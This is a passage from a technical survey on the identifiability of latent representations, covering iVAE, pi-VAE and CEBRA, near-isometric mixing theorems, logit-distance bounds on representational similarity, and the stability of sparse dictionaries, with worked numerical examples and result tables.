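Joint diagonalisation chooses the θ that makes this covariance zero. If c really is zero and v is not 1, only the true axes qualify, apart from reordering and changes of sign. Otherwise the method returns axes that are wrong by an angle t, where

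tan 2t = 2c/(v − 1).

| v | c | Correlation in condition 2 | Error t | MCC in condition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 9.2° | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 22.5° | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 39.3° | 0.77 |
| 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 35.0° | 0.82 |

A small violation therefore causes a larger error when the auxiliary variable is weak. With the covariance fixed at 0.5, lowering v from 4 to 1.2 raises the error from 9 degrees to 39. Most of that increase remains if we fix the correlation at 0.25 instead. For small c, the error is about c/(v − 1) radians, which is again the violation divided by the curvature. The identifiability condition requires only that v differ from 1, so it can hold even when the error is large.

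A weak u also magnifies sampling error. Suppose c = 0 and the analyst knows the covariance in condition 1 exactly but has only 1,000 samples from condition 2. The recovered axes are then typically off by about 1.2 degrees when v = 4 and about 10 degrees when v = 1.2. More data would shrink these errors but not the errors in the table.

The covariances can't reveal the mistake either. The two conditions together supply six numbers, two variances and a covariance from each. The model has six free parameters, the four entries of A and the two variances in condition 2, so it fits those numbers exactly for any value of c. A third condition would add three numbers but only two parameters, so the data could then contradict the assumption.

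### How auxiliary variables fail

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved a related theorem without assuming a particular family of distributions. Their method trains a classifier to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs with u shuffled. They describe sufficient variation in u as the theorem's only assumption that is neither weak nor natural. It requires u to have a "strong and diverse" effect on the latents.

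An auxiliary variable can have a strong effect on the data without having a diverse one. Khemakhem and colleagues generated time series in segments and shifted the mean of one observed variable sharply from segment to segment. Time-contrastive learning, an earlier method, trains a classifier to predict each sample's segment. The classifier did this well using only the shifted variable, without separating the latents, so the method failed to recover them. The iVAE avoided this failure because it has to model the whole distribution of x.

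In the two-condition example, the violation is that the latents are still dependent given u. This happens whenever the label is too coarse to account for everything the latents have in common. For instance, if u records only whether a text is legal, formality and sentence length may still be correlated among legal texts.

Wrong labels can also make the latents dependent. Suppose two latents are independent with variance 1 given the true label, and both have mean 0 under label A and mean 2 under label B. If 10% of the samples labelled B belong to A, the latents have a covariance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36 among the samples labelled B, or a correlation of 0.26. Khemakhem and colleagues allow u to be a noisy class label, but their theorem then requires the latents to be independent given the noisy label.

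An analyst who has no labels and computes u from x instead is likely to fail, as Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner explain in an appendix. Let x₁ = s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are independent latents, and set u = x₁. Given u, s₁ must equal u − s₂, so the latents are perfectly dependent. If the latents are standard Gaussians, adding noise of variance 1 to u only weakens their correlation given u from −1 to −0.5. More generally, if a function of x could serve as u, x alone would identify the latents, which is impossible when f may be any function. So u must contain information that x lacks, which counts against labels obtained by clustering the activations or running a classifier on them. The preceding activation in a sequence is a legitimate candidate, provided the current latents are independent given it.

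The theory also fails if u changes the mixing function f. Suppose the latents are standard Gaussians in both conditions, but in condition 2 the network stretches activations by a factor of 2 along the diagonal between the true axes. A method that assumes a fixed f attributes the stretch to a latent whose variance rose from 1 to 4. It returns axes at 45 degrees to the true ones and fits both conditions perfectly, although u had no effect on the latents. If u may change f freely, each condition becomes a separate problem with no auxiliary variable. A text's language is a doubtful choice of u because it could change the directions a network uses as well as how often it uses them.

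### Latents that collapse onto the label

Training can fail even when u meets every condition. An iVAE learns an approximate posterior q(z | x, u), which estimates the latents from the observation and the label together, by maximising

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x, u) ‖ p(z | u)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises departure from the label prior p(z | u). Kim, Liu and Wei (2022), in *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE*, study the case in which q(z | x, u) equals p(z | u) for every sample. The penalty is then zero, but the inferred latents carry no information about x beyond what the label gives. A plot of these latents, coloured by label, would show whatever structure the label prior has, even if the observations were pure noise.

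Some pull towards the label is correct. If a latent has mean μ(u) and variance 1 given u, and x is the latent plus noise of variance γ, the best estimate of the latent is

(x + γμ(u))/(1 + γ).

With γ = 9, the label's mean gets 90% of the weight and the observation 10%. In a collapsed solution, the observation gets no weight. Kim and colleagues prove that, under two technical conditions on the reconstruction error, for any given iVAE some collapsed solution has a lower loss once the noise is large enough.

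In one of their simulations, whose latents form two circles, the iVAE's latents had an R² of only 0.28 with the true ones. The part of the iVAE's encoder that sees only x had an R² of 0.78, so combining its output with the label prior made the estimates much worse. As a remedy, Kim and colleagues mix the two:

α q(z | x) + (1 − α) q(z | x, u),

with α chosen for each sample to give the tightest bound on the likelihood. An encoder without access to u generally can't reproduce a prior that depends on u, which blocks the collapse. Their method, CI-iVAE, raised the R² to 0.92 and the MCC from 0.62 to 0.83.

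They also applied both methods to brain scans from a large study of adolescents, with age, sex, puberty level and a score for behavioural problems as u. They then used the encoder to compute latents from new scans alone, and tried to predict u from those latents.

| Input to the predictor | Errors in predicting sex | F1 for puberty level |
|---|---|---|
| Raw imaging measures | 10.5% | 0.53 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 36.8% | 0.19 |
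| iVAE | 47.9% | 0.05 |
| CI-iVAE | 8.6% | 0.56 |

The iVAE's latents were almost useless for predicting sex, even though sex was one of the training labels. The CI-iVAE clearly kept more of the information in the scans. That doesn't show that its latents are the true factors, and in the simulations, where the true factors were known, its MCC stayed below 0.9.

### Behavioural labels in neuroscience

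Neuroscientists often record an animal's behavior along with its neural activity, which gives them natural candidates for u. Zhou and Wei (2020), in *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE*, adapted the iVAE to spike counts. Their model, pi-VAE, makes the same assumptions about the labels as the iVAE. Zhou and Wei acknowledge that real data may violate these assumptions and that they can't check identifiability directly without knowing the ground truth.

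They fitted four latents to 192 neurons in a monkey that reached in eight directions, using the reach direction as u. The first two latents separated the directions and arranged them much like the actual targets, while the other two tracked the movement over time. With Gaussian latents whose means and variances both depend on u, the theorem requires 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 values of u, one more than the experiment had. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the latents may still be right, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The two latents that track time also depend only weakly on direction, so their axes are the most prone to the magnified errors described in the two-condition example.

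When Zhou and Wei trained an ordinary VAE without the labels, its latent coordinates mixed direction and time. It still fitted new data almost as well as pi-VAE, with an average log-likelihood of −123.4 compared with −123.0.

To test whether the labels had simply imposed the tidy arrangement, Zhou and Wei trained pi-VAE with labels and then inferred the latents from neural activity alone. The structure was more diffuse but otherwise similar, so the latents had not completely collapsed onto the labels, though the labels could still have influenced training. Better evidence comes from a rat running along a 1.6-metre track, with position and running direction as u. After Zhou and Wei subtracted the part of the latents that the labels predict, one of the two latents still oscillated at about 10 cycles per second. The brain's local electrical field, recorded separately, had a peak at the same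 frequency, so this latent had captured something real that was not in the labels.

*Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2022) presents CEBRA, which has no explicit model of how the latents produce the neural activity. CEBRA trains an encoder so that moments with similar labels lie close together in latent space and other moments lie farther apart. The analyst doesn't have to choose a distribution for the latents, but the choice of label still determines which moments the encoder places close together.

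Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA with shuffled labels on the same rat recordings. With the true positions and directions, a decoder could locate the rat from the latents with a median error of 5.8 cm. With shuffled labels, the latents had no visible structure, the training loss was considerably higher, and the error rose to 44.7 cm. Random guesses would have a median error of about 47 cm if the rat spent equal time everywhere on the track. When the researchers used only time, not behaviour, to decide which moments belonged together, the latents again formed a loop that followed the rat's position, so the loop doesn't depend on the position labels.

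Shuffling the labels doesn't always destroy the structure. In *neuro2voc* (2025), which applies CEBRA to neural activity during song, training on shuffled syllable labels still produced clear clusters, arranged in the order of the syllables in the song, though the boundaries between syllables were more distinct with the true labels. This may be because activity changes smoothly over time, so an encoder can place neighbouring moments close together without useful labels. Clusters alone are therefore weak evidence that the labels contributed to the structure.

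A successful shuffle test shows only that the labels are related to the activity, and the theory requires much more. In the two-condition example with v = 1.2 and c = 0.5, shuffling the condition labels would give both groups the same covariance matrix, so every rotation would be equally good. The true labels would single out one set of axes, and the analyst might take this contrast as confirmation of axes that are wrong by 39 degrees. CEBRA's consistency measures have a similar limit because they compare latents after a linear regression, which ignores any rotation.

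### Guarantees without an auxiliary variable

Some theorems don't use u and instead restrict f and the latents' distribution. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the latents follow a mixture of Gaussians and that f is piecewise affine, made of linear pieces with constant offsets, as in a ReLU network. The analyst doesn't need to know which Gaussian a sample came from or how many Gaussians there are. Under a mild condition that limits the extent to which f may map different latents to the same observation, the data determine the latents' distribution up to a linear map and a shift.

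Removing the linear map requires assumptions much like the iVAE's. The latents must be independent within each Gaussian, and between some pair of Gaussians, each latent's variance must change by a different factor. In the two-condition example, these factors are v and 1. An unobserved group replaces u, so the analyst doesn't have to find a suitable label. However, a correlation within the groups would still turn the axes.

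Kivva and colleagues show that identifiability fails if either f or the latents' distribution is unrestricted. Restricting the latents to Gaussian mixtures is not enough if f(z) = |z|, because equal mixtures of narrow Gaussians centred at −2, −1 and 3 and at −2, 1 and 3 then give exactly the same data, although no shift or rescaling turns one into the other. Kivva and colleagues also caution that the piecewise affine assumption may not hold for real-world problems, and that their results concern the exact likelihood, which is hard to maximise in practice.

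Willetts and Paige (2021), in *I Don't Need u*, compared iVAEs with VaDE, a VAE that learns its own clusters of latents. They trained each model repeatedly on image data and found no statistically significant difference between the two methods in how well runs agreed. Ordinary VAEs did only slightly worse. Agreement between runs doesn't show that either method found the true latents, and Willetts and Paige stress that the choice of u decides which latents a model learns. Grouping objects by shape may lead to different latents than grouping them by colour. If both groupings met the iVAE's conditions, sufficient data and successful training would give the same latents, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each. If two well-trained models with different choices of u differ by more than that, at least one choice doesn't meet the conditions.

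## How small must a violation be for the coordinates to survive?

With linear mixing, the recovered axes can differ from the true ones only by a rotation, and the objective has a clear minimum near the true angle. The error that a small violation causes is therefore the objective's slope at the true angle divided by its curvature there. Nonlinear mixing allows the recovered coordinates to be wrong in many more ways, and some identifiability theorems guarantee nothing if their assumptions are even slightly violated.

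### Theorems with no approximate version

The theorem of Kivva and colleagues assumes that the mixing function f is piecewise affine. Flat pieces can approximate any curved surface, as polygons approximate a circle. Buchholz and Schölkopf explain why this flexibility makes such a theorem brittle.

Suppose that the mixing function f is identifiable within some class of functions, and that members of this class can approximate every continuous, injective function as closely as we like. (An injective function never maps two different latents to the same observation.) Nonlinear ICA isn't identifiable outside the class, so some wrong mixing function f′ reproduces the data with entirely different latents. The class then contains a sequence of functions that approaches f′. None of these functions fits the data perfectly, so they don't contradict the identifiability of f, but their misfit shrinks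 towards zero while their latents stay wrong.

A larger sample can exclude more of these functions, but no fixed sample size can exclude them all. If the data distribution under one of them has a KL divergence of 0.0001 from the true distribution, each sample adds an average of 0.0001 to the log odds against that function, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 46,000 samples. For a later function with a divergence of 0.000001, it takes about 4.6 million.

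It also makes no sense to ask how nearly the assumption holds, because every continuous, injective mixing function is a limit of piecewise affine ones and so counts as "almost piecewise affine." The same problem affects polynomial mixing, which other theorems assume. Buchholz and Schölkopf compare this to the difference between analytic functions, which equal a power series, and functions that are merely smooth. Data can hardly distinguish the two classes, but values on any short interval determine an analytic function everywhere and leave a smooth function almost unconstrained outside the interval.

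To see what happens in training, Buchholz and Schölkopf took two standard Gaussian latents and a map that swirls the plane, rotating each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The angle rises from zero at the centre to about 105 degrees at a distance of 0.71 and returns to zero at a distance of 1. The swirl leaves the distribution of a round Gaussian cloud unchanged. They trained a ReLU network to imitate the swirl, with a mean error below 0.001, and used this piecewise linear network as the true mixing function.

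Kivva and colleagues' theorem implies that the data determine this function up to a linear map. The researchers trained a VAE on the data, starting the decoder at the true mixing function and the encoder at its inverse. Training moved away from this solution and ended at a plain rotation or reflection of the data, with no swirl. The true mixing function, with the swirl, fits the data very slightly better, but the VAE's bias toward simple maps outweighed that advantage. A single demonstration can't show how often this happens, and a VAE doesn't maximise the likelihood exactly, but the result shows that a learning method's biases can determine which coordinates it learns even when a theorem guarantees that the data identify them.

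### Mixing that hardly stretches

A more restrictive class of maps, the local isometries, can avoid this problem. A local isometry preserves the length of every short step. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube is a local isometry, but stretching a sheet of rubber isn't. In symbols, f is a local isometry if Df(s)ᵀDf(s) = I at every point s, where Df is the matrix of partial derivatives of f.

Horan, Richardson and Weiss proved in 2021 that if the latents are independent and non-Gaussian and f is a local isometry, the data determine the latents up to order and sign. The proof starts from two local isometries, f and g, that produce the same data. Applying f and then the inverse of g maps one set of latents to the other without stretching. A map from d dimensions to d dimensions that never stretches must be a rigid motion, so the two sets of latents differ by at most a rotation, a reflection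 and a shift. Linear ICA then removes the rotation.

Buchholz and Schölkopf extend both steps to mixing functions that stretch a little. They measure the stretching through the singular values σᵢ of Df, which are the factors by which f lengthens or shortens small steps in different directions. The distance from a rotation at one point is

dist(Df) = √Σᵢ(σᵢ − 1)².

A map that stretches by 10% in one direction and shrinks by 10% in another has a distance of 0.14. To obtain a single number for the whole map, they add the corresponding distance for the inverse and integrate over the region Ω where the latents lie:

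Θᵖ = ∫ [dist(Df)ᵖ + dist((Df)⁻¹)ᵖ] ds.

Θ is zero for a local isometry (apart from a reflection, which they set aside), and p is a fixed exponent greater than 1.

The first step of the extended proof relies on a rigidity theorem that Friesecke, James and Müller published in 2002 for the study of elastic materials. Let u be a map from d dimensions to d dimensions whose derivative is close to some rotation at every point. The rotation may differ from point to point, so one might expect u to turn gradually and end up far from any single rigid motion. The theorem rules this out:

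min over rigid motions L of ‖u − L‖ ≤ C (∫ dist(Du)ᵖ ds)^(1/p).

Turning gradually requires stretching. Bending a square sheet of rubber within its own plane, so that two opposite edges make an angle of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), stretches the outside of the bend by about 5% and shrinks the inside by the same amount. The constant C depends on the shape of the region, however. In a strip ten times as long as it is wide, the same 5% allows the ends to turn by 1 radian (57 degrees).

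To apply the theorem, consider all models that reproduce the distribution of x exactly, and choose the one whose inverse is closest to a local isometry. Call its mixing function g. Since the true f is among the candidates, the inverse of g is at least as close to an isometry as the inverse of f. The map from the true latents s to the recovered ones, which applies f and then the inverse of g, therefore stretches little, and the rigidity theorem gives

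recovered latents = As + b + h(s), with the size of h at most C₁Θ(f).

Here A is a rotation, b is a shift, and h is a nonlinear remainder that vanishes when f is a local isometry.

Real mixing may be nearly isometric if it resembles a random smooth function. Buchholz and Schölkopf show that such functions become nearly isometric when the observations have many more dimensions than the latents. With d latents and D observed dimensions, the expected squared distance from an isometry at a point is at most (d² + d)/D. In a space as wide as Gemma-2-2b's activations (2,304 dimensions), this bound allows a typical stretch of about 7% for 10 latents and about 21% for 100. A trained network is not a random function, though, and the theory doesn't cover a dictionary with more latents than the activation has dimensions.

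The theorem also requires the latents to fill a connected region, with a density that stays above some positive value throughout. If they form two separate clusters, f can rotate one cluster relative to the other without stretching either. A feature that is usually off and otherwise clearly on separates the latents into two such clusters. The guarantee therefore applies better to latents that vary smoothly than to the sparse features researchers look for in language models.

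### Mixing that is almost linear

After the first step, the problem is almost linear ICA:

x = As + ηh(s).

The number η sets the size of the nonlinear part. We can assume that h has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the latents, because A absorbs anything that a linear regression on s could predict. ICA algorithms typically whiten the data and then look for directions w at which the average of some function G(w·x) reaches a local maximum or minimum. When η = 0, the true directions have this property, provided that for each latent (scaled to variance 1)

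α = E[s G′(s) − G″(s)] ≠ 0.

If G is the fourth power, α is four times the excess kurtosis. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that for small enough η, there is still a maximum or minimum at a distance proportional to η from each true direction. To a first approximation, this distance is η times a term that depends on h, divided by α, so it is largest for latents that are nearly Gaussian.

A nonlinear part that looks negligible can still turn the axes noticeably. Take two independent Laplace latents with variance 1 and let

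x₁ = s₁ + η(s₂³ − 6s₂)/√54
x₂ = s₂.

The nonlinear term has variance η² and is uncorrelated with both latents. If G is the fourth power, the formula predicts that the direction recovered for s₂ tilts towards s₁ by 2.45η radians. With η = 0.01, the tilt is 1.4 degrees. With η = 0.1, the nonlinear term supplies only 1% of the variance of x₁, but the predicted tilt is 14 degrees, and numerical maximization gives 17 degrees. The tilt is this large partly because the cube and the fourth power both weight extreme values heavily.

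Buchholz and Schölkopf also prove that

MCC ≥ 1 − C₂η².

The error in the directions is proportional to η, but the loss of MCC is proportional to η² because the correlation between two directions at a small angle t is about 1 − t²/2. Their proof bounds the MCC below by 1 − c₂²/2 − c₃²/2, where c₂ is the relative amount of other latents in a recovered latent and c₃ is the relative size of its nonlinear part. If both are 10%, the MCC is at least 0.99. The terms are squared because the latents are independent. For dependent latents, their general bound is 1 − 2c₂ − 2c₃, which guarantees an MCC of only 0.6 when both are 10%.

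An experiment with five Laplace latents and a cubic distortion tested these rates, using a million samples and the FastICA algorithm. The errors grew roughly as predicted for η between 0.01 and 0.1, but the estimated directions were already badly wrong at about 0.1. The algorithm started at the true directions, so the experiment confirms that a good solution exists nearby but doesn't test whether an analyst could find it. The theorem is limited in the same way. Gradient ascent or descent reaches the good solution if it starts close enough, but other maxima and minima may exist, as they can even in exactly linear ICA.

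Some violations don't change the solution, such as assuming Laplace latents when they are logistic. Forré notes that the wrong density still increases sampling error, which more data can reduce.

### From the two steps to one bound

Combining the two steps gives the final guarantee. Find the most isometric model that fits the data, run linear ICA on its latents, and, if Θ(f) is small enough,

MCC ≥ 1 − C₃Θ(f)².

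The theory gives no value for C₃, which depends on the number of latents, the region they fill, their density and the function G. If Θ(f) = 0.1, the bound guarantees an MCC of at least 0.99 when C₃ is 1, but gives no useful guarantee when C₃ is 100. The example of the long rubber strip shows that the shape of the region alone can make such constants large.

An analyst doesn't know Θ(f) either, because f is unknown. In principle, the analyst could measure how much the inverse of the chosen g distorts distances. This gives only a lower bound on the distortion of the true inverse, because g is the most isometric candidate. The analyst could therefore learn from the data that the true mixing is far from isometric, but could never confirm that it is close.

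Finding g also requires searching all models that reproduce the data distribution exactly, which Buchholz and Schölkopf acknowledge is non-convex and difficult in practice. They don't offer an algorithm for it. Their bound also assumes that the latents are exactly independent, so it doesn't cover cases where correlated factors and slight stretching occur together.

The assumption of unlimited data matters more than usual here, because the theorem requires the analyst to know the exact surface on which the observations lie. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that, by a theorem of John Nash, local isometries can approximate any such surface if they can crumple finely enough. So when noise or a finite sample blurs the surface, the density problem returns, and an analyst would have to penalise sharp bends as well as stretching.

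Other work treats finite samples but requires the assumptions to hold exactly. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) proves that the MCC reaches 1 − ε with high probability once the number of samples exceeds a bound that grows as 1/ε². The bound also depends on the curvature of the loss at the true solution, and one part of it grows eightfold when the smallest curvature halves with the other constants fixed. In practice, analysts face both finite samples and false assumptions.

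### Observations that stay dependent given the latents

*Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) relaxes an assumption about noise. Earlier theorems assume that the observed variables can be divided into three blocks, x_a, x_b and x_c, that are independent given the latents z. In the paper's example of a chest X-ray, z is the state of the patient's lung cancer. How deeply the patient breathed in affects several regions of the image, so these regions remain dependent even among patients whose cancer is in the same state. The disease may itself affect how deeply the patient breathes in.

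The argument is easiest to follow if z has only a few possible states, because the operators in the paper are then ordinary matrices. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the distributions of x_a in each state. For a given value of x_b, let Λ be the diagonal matrix that lists its probability in each state. If the blocks are independent given z, then

K = LΛL⁻¹,

where K is a matrix that the analyst can compute from the observed variables alone. The right-hand side is an eigendecomposition. The eigenvalues of K are therefore the probabilities p(x_b | z), and its eigenvectors are the distributions of x_a. Three observed blocks are enough to reveal the hidden states.

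When the blocks are still dependent given z, the equation becomes

K + Per = LΛL⁻¹.

Per, which Li and colleagues call the perturbation operator, can move each eigenvalue by at most κ‖Per‖, where κ is the condition number of L. The condition number is large when different states produce similar distributions of x_a. If ‖Per‖ is smaller than the smallest gap between eigenvalues divided by 2κ (less a small margin), the eigenvalues stay separate.

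Suppose x_b is positive for 80% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and x_a is positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The gap between the eigenvalues is 0.5 and κ is about 1.46, so the two states remain distinguishable as long as ‖Per‖ is below about 0.17. If x_b were positive for 40% of ill patients instead of 80%, the limit would fall to 0.03.

Below this limit, and under some regularity conditions, the theorem guarantees exact subspace recovery, meaning that the recovered latents are an invertible function of the true ones. The fitted probabilities may still be inexact. A perturbation might change 80% and 30% to 75% and 35%, but there would still be two states, each corresponding to a true one.

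The condition is hard to satisfy if z varies continuously. The probability density p(x_b | z) then usually varies continuously too, so its values fill an interval. The smallest gap is zero, so no perturbation is allowed. The exact result therefore seems to apply mainly to latents with separate states, although Li and colleagues tested it on Gaussian latents.

When the perturbation may exceed the limit, a second theorem bounds the distance between the recovered latents and the nearest invertible function of the true ones:

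error ≤ (κP + κ̂P̂)/c.

P is an upper bound on ‖Per‖, and κ̂ and P̂ are the fitted model's values of κ and P. The constant c measures how strongly the distribution of x_b responds to a change in the latents. If κ and κ̂ are 1.5, P and P̂ are 0.05, and c is 0.5, the error is at most 0.3. Halving c doubles this bound, so the same violation can again cause a larger error when x_b responds weakly to the latents.

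An invertible function can still mix the latents thoroughly. To recover each latent individually, Li and colleagues assume that the latents are independent, that they satisfy structural sparsity (the condition Zheng and Zhang used), and that the perturbation is below the limit. They have no approximate guarantee for individual latents and leave that to future work.

The analyst can't observe the size of the perturbation, because computing Per requires the distributions of the blocks given z, which the method is meant to learn. The paper's upper bound on Per depends on the same hidden quantities. The analyst therefore can't tell from the data whether the exact guarantee applies.

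In simulations the researchers can set the violation themselves. They generated three independent Gaussian latents and nine observed variables in three blocks, with a noise term of strength τ that all the blocks share. A small τ was meant to satisfy the exact theorem, and a larger τ to exceed its limit. Their method is a VAE with a separate model of noise that depends on the latents. With its best settings, it reached an MCC of 0.87 on the synthetic data. They also compared it with a VAE that assumes the blocks are independent given the latents, using more latents:

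| Number of latents | MCC, independent blocks assumed | MCC, dependent noise modelled |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Modelling the dependence clearly helps, but at 18 latents even the better method is far from recovering the individual coordinates. The settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Reducing the weight of the sparsity penalty from 1 to 0.01 lowered the MCC from 0.87 to 0.70, and an analyst who didn't know the true latents couldn't use the MCC to choose the weight. The data with three latents were fairly easy, because six of the nine observed variables depended on only one latent each. With the larger τ, the method had the highest R² of all the methods tested, but R² doesn't measure whether the individual latents are right.

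Li and colleagues also used their latents to identify people in photographs from a data set of 4,101 people. Accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 93.1% for the VAE that assumes independent blocks. The higher accuracy suggests that the latents retain useful information about identity, but we can't tell from it whether the model recovered the true latents, because nobody knows what they are for these photographs.

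### Models that make nearly the same predictions

Exact identifiability theorems compare models whose distributions are equal, but two training runs almost never produce equal distributions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether models with nearly equal distributions must have similar representations. They studied a family that includes language models and many classifiers, in which

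p(y | x) ∝ exp(r(x)·w(y)).

Here x is an input, r(x) is the network's final-layer representation of it, and w(y) is an output vector for the label or next token y. If two such models assign the same probabilities to every label for every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's, provided the vectors span the whole space. Even this exact result doesn't fix the coordinates, because a linear map can rotate them. It reduces a nonlinear problem to a linear one, and an analyst could then assume sparsity or independence to solve that.

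The result fails when the distributions are merely close in KL divergence. For example, two models can have the same four labels, A, B, C and D, with output vectors of length ρ spaced 90 degrees apart around a circle. The order around the circle is A, B, C, D in one model and A, C, B, D in the other. Each input's representation has length 1 and points towards its correct label. For large ρ, both models are almost certain of the correct label. They disagree only about which wrong labels are more likely, and this disagreement adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, which weights each label by its probability.

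| Length ρ | KL divergence | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.129 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 14.1 | 0.5 |

The mean canonical correlation is 1 if a linear map turns one set of representations into the other, and 0 if the two sets are linearly unrelated. It stays at 0.5 in this example because the representations never change. The logit distance compares the models' logits, r(x)·w(y), and grows with ρ.

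Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have very different representations at any KL divergence above zero. In their simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001. It follows that if each input has only one correct label, two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have very different representations. Language models may have the same problem, because often all but a few next tokens have negligible probability.

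To obtain a positive result, the researchers defined a distance that is sensitive to differences on improbable labels. For each label, it measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled log-probabilities varies across inputs. It makes a similar comparison across labels for each input, and the distance is the largest of these discrepancies. If it is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, then a measure of their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. That measure can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0002 for 2,304.

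They also looked for the effect in trained networks. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional representations, trained on CIFAR-10, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships in one network, and between those for automobiles and horses in the other. These networks illustrate that nearly equal performance doesn't imply similar representations, but they aren't an example of nearly equal distributions, because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. The new bound was also uninformative for these networks.

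Nielsen and colleagues also trained 20 networks on simpler synthetic data at each of several widths from 16 to 256. The wider networks had distributions closer to each other under the new distance, and their representations were more similar. This suggests that wide networks may avoid the worst cases for reasons the theorem doesn't capture.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, obtained a simpler guarantee from the logit distance, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' logits. For representations with m dimensions,

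mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)²/(mμ),

where μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. The guarantee is weak if some direction of the representation barely affects the logits, since μ is then small. In the four-label example the bound is zero for every ρ, which is consistent with the actual value of 0.5.

They also proved that the KL divergence does bound the logit distance if both models give every label a probability of at least τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000. They also showed that the dependence on τ can't be improved much.

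The choice of distance matters in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising the KL divergence. In experiments on synthetic and image data, students trained to match the teacher's logits had representations closer to a linear transformation of the teacher's than students trained on the KL divergence did. Linear classifiers also predicted human-interpretable concepts more accurately from the logit-matched students' representations.

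## How stable are sparse dictionaries when the sparse model holds only approximately?

Real activations are unlikely to be exactly sparse, and autoencoders don't reconstruct them perfectly. Sparse coding still has a guarantee for approximate fits, which many nonlinear identifiability theorems don't provide. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) proved in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that two sparse dictionaries that both fit the data closely must be nearly the same if the data are varied enough.

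### Why a second dictionary has to resemble the first

Let each data point be x = Dz + noise. D has m columns, known as atoms, at most k entries of z are nonzero, and the noise has length at most η. Suppose that another dictionary D′ with m atoms also fits every point to within η, using at most k atoms per point. The fitted point then differs from the noiseless one, Dz, by at most ε = 2η. If ε is below a certain limit, then after reordering and rescaling the atoms of D′,

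‖dⱼ − d′ⱼ‖ ≤ C₁ε for every j.

Halving the noise halves the bound. The theorem makes assumptions only about the size and fit of D′, so D′ can come from any algorithm. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) contains a related uniqueness theorem for "efficient" sparse dictionaries.

The proof requires enough data points with the same support. All such points lie in one k-dimensional flat space. D′ has only C(m, k) possible supports, the number of ways to choose k atoms from m, so if more than (k − 1)C(m, k) points share a support in D, at least k of them must also share one in D′. If every set of k of these points is linearly independent, those k points determine the flat space, and D′ must have a flat space close to it. The atoms can then be found from where these spaces intersect. For example, if one support is {2, 5} and another is {5, 9}, the two planes meet along the direction of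 atom 5, and the matching planes of D′ must meet close to the same line.

Each atom must therefore be the only one common to all the supports that contain it. The atoms in any two of these supports must also be linearly independent together, and every atom must belong to the same number of supports. For example, if we arrange 16 atoms in a 4-by-4 grid and treat each row and column as a support, each atom is the only one that its row and column share. The data then need to include only these eight supports, out of the 1,820 possible supports of four atoms. In this example, even if D′ has one atom too many, it must contain close copies of at least 15 of the 16.

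The proof can require a very large number of points, about two trillion for 64 atoms with eight active. In simulations of small cases, a small fraction of the number the proof requires was usually enough. The constant C₁ is also hard to compute. It is large when the flat spaces meet at small angles or when the points on some support hardly vary in one direction.

Some limit on ε is unavoidable. If two perpendicular features of strength 1 never occur together, an atom halfway between them, ½(d₁ + d₂), fits each with an error of 0.71, so one atom can replace two once we tolerate errors that large.

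The theorem doesn't cover codes with many small nonzero entries unless we count those entries as noise. Suppose ten features have strength 1 and 1,000 others have strength 0.01, all in nearly perpendicular directions. The small entries supply only 1% of the activation's squared length, but their combined length is 0.32, so ε is about 0.63. With unit-length atoms and strengths of at most 1, the theorem's limit on ε is at most 0.24 when k is 2 or more, so it guarantees nothing here, although the activation looks almost perfectly sparse.

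Features that always occur together are another exception. The data then reveal only the plane that contains them, and as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, reconstruction can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. The same problem arises if only one feature depends on the other. If "golden retriever" never occurs without "dog", then for any number c

a·dog + b·retriever = (a − cb)·dog + b·(retriever + c·dog).

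The right-hand side uses no more atoms than the left, so sparsity can't rule out the mixed atom. If the two strengths are always equal, setting c = 1 uses one fewer atom, and the same reduction causes feature absorption in sparse autoencoders.

### How nearly parallel atoms magnify errors

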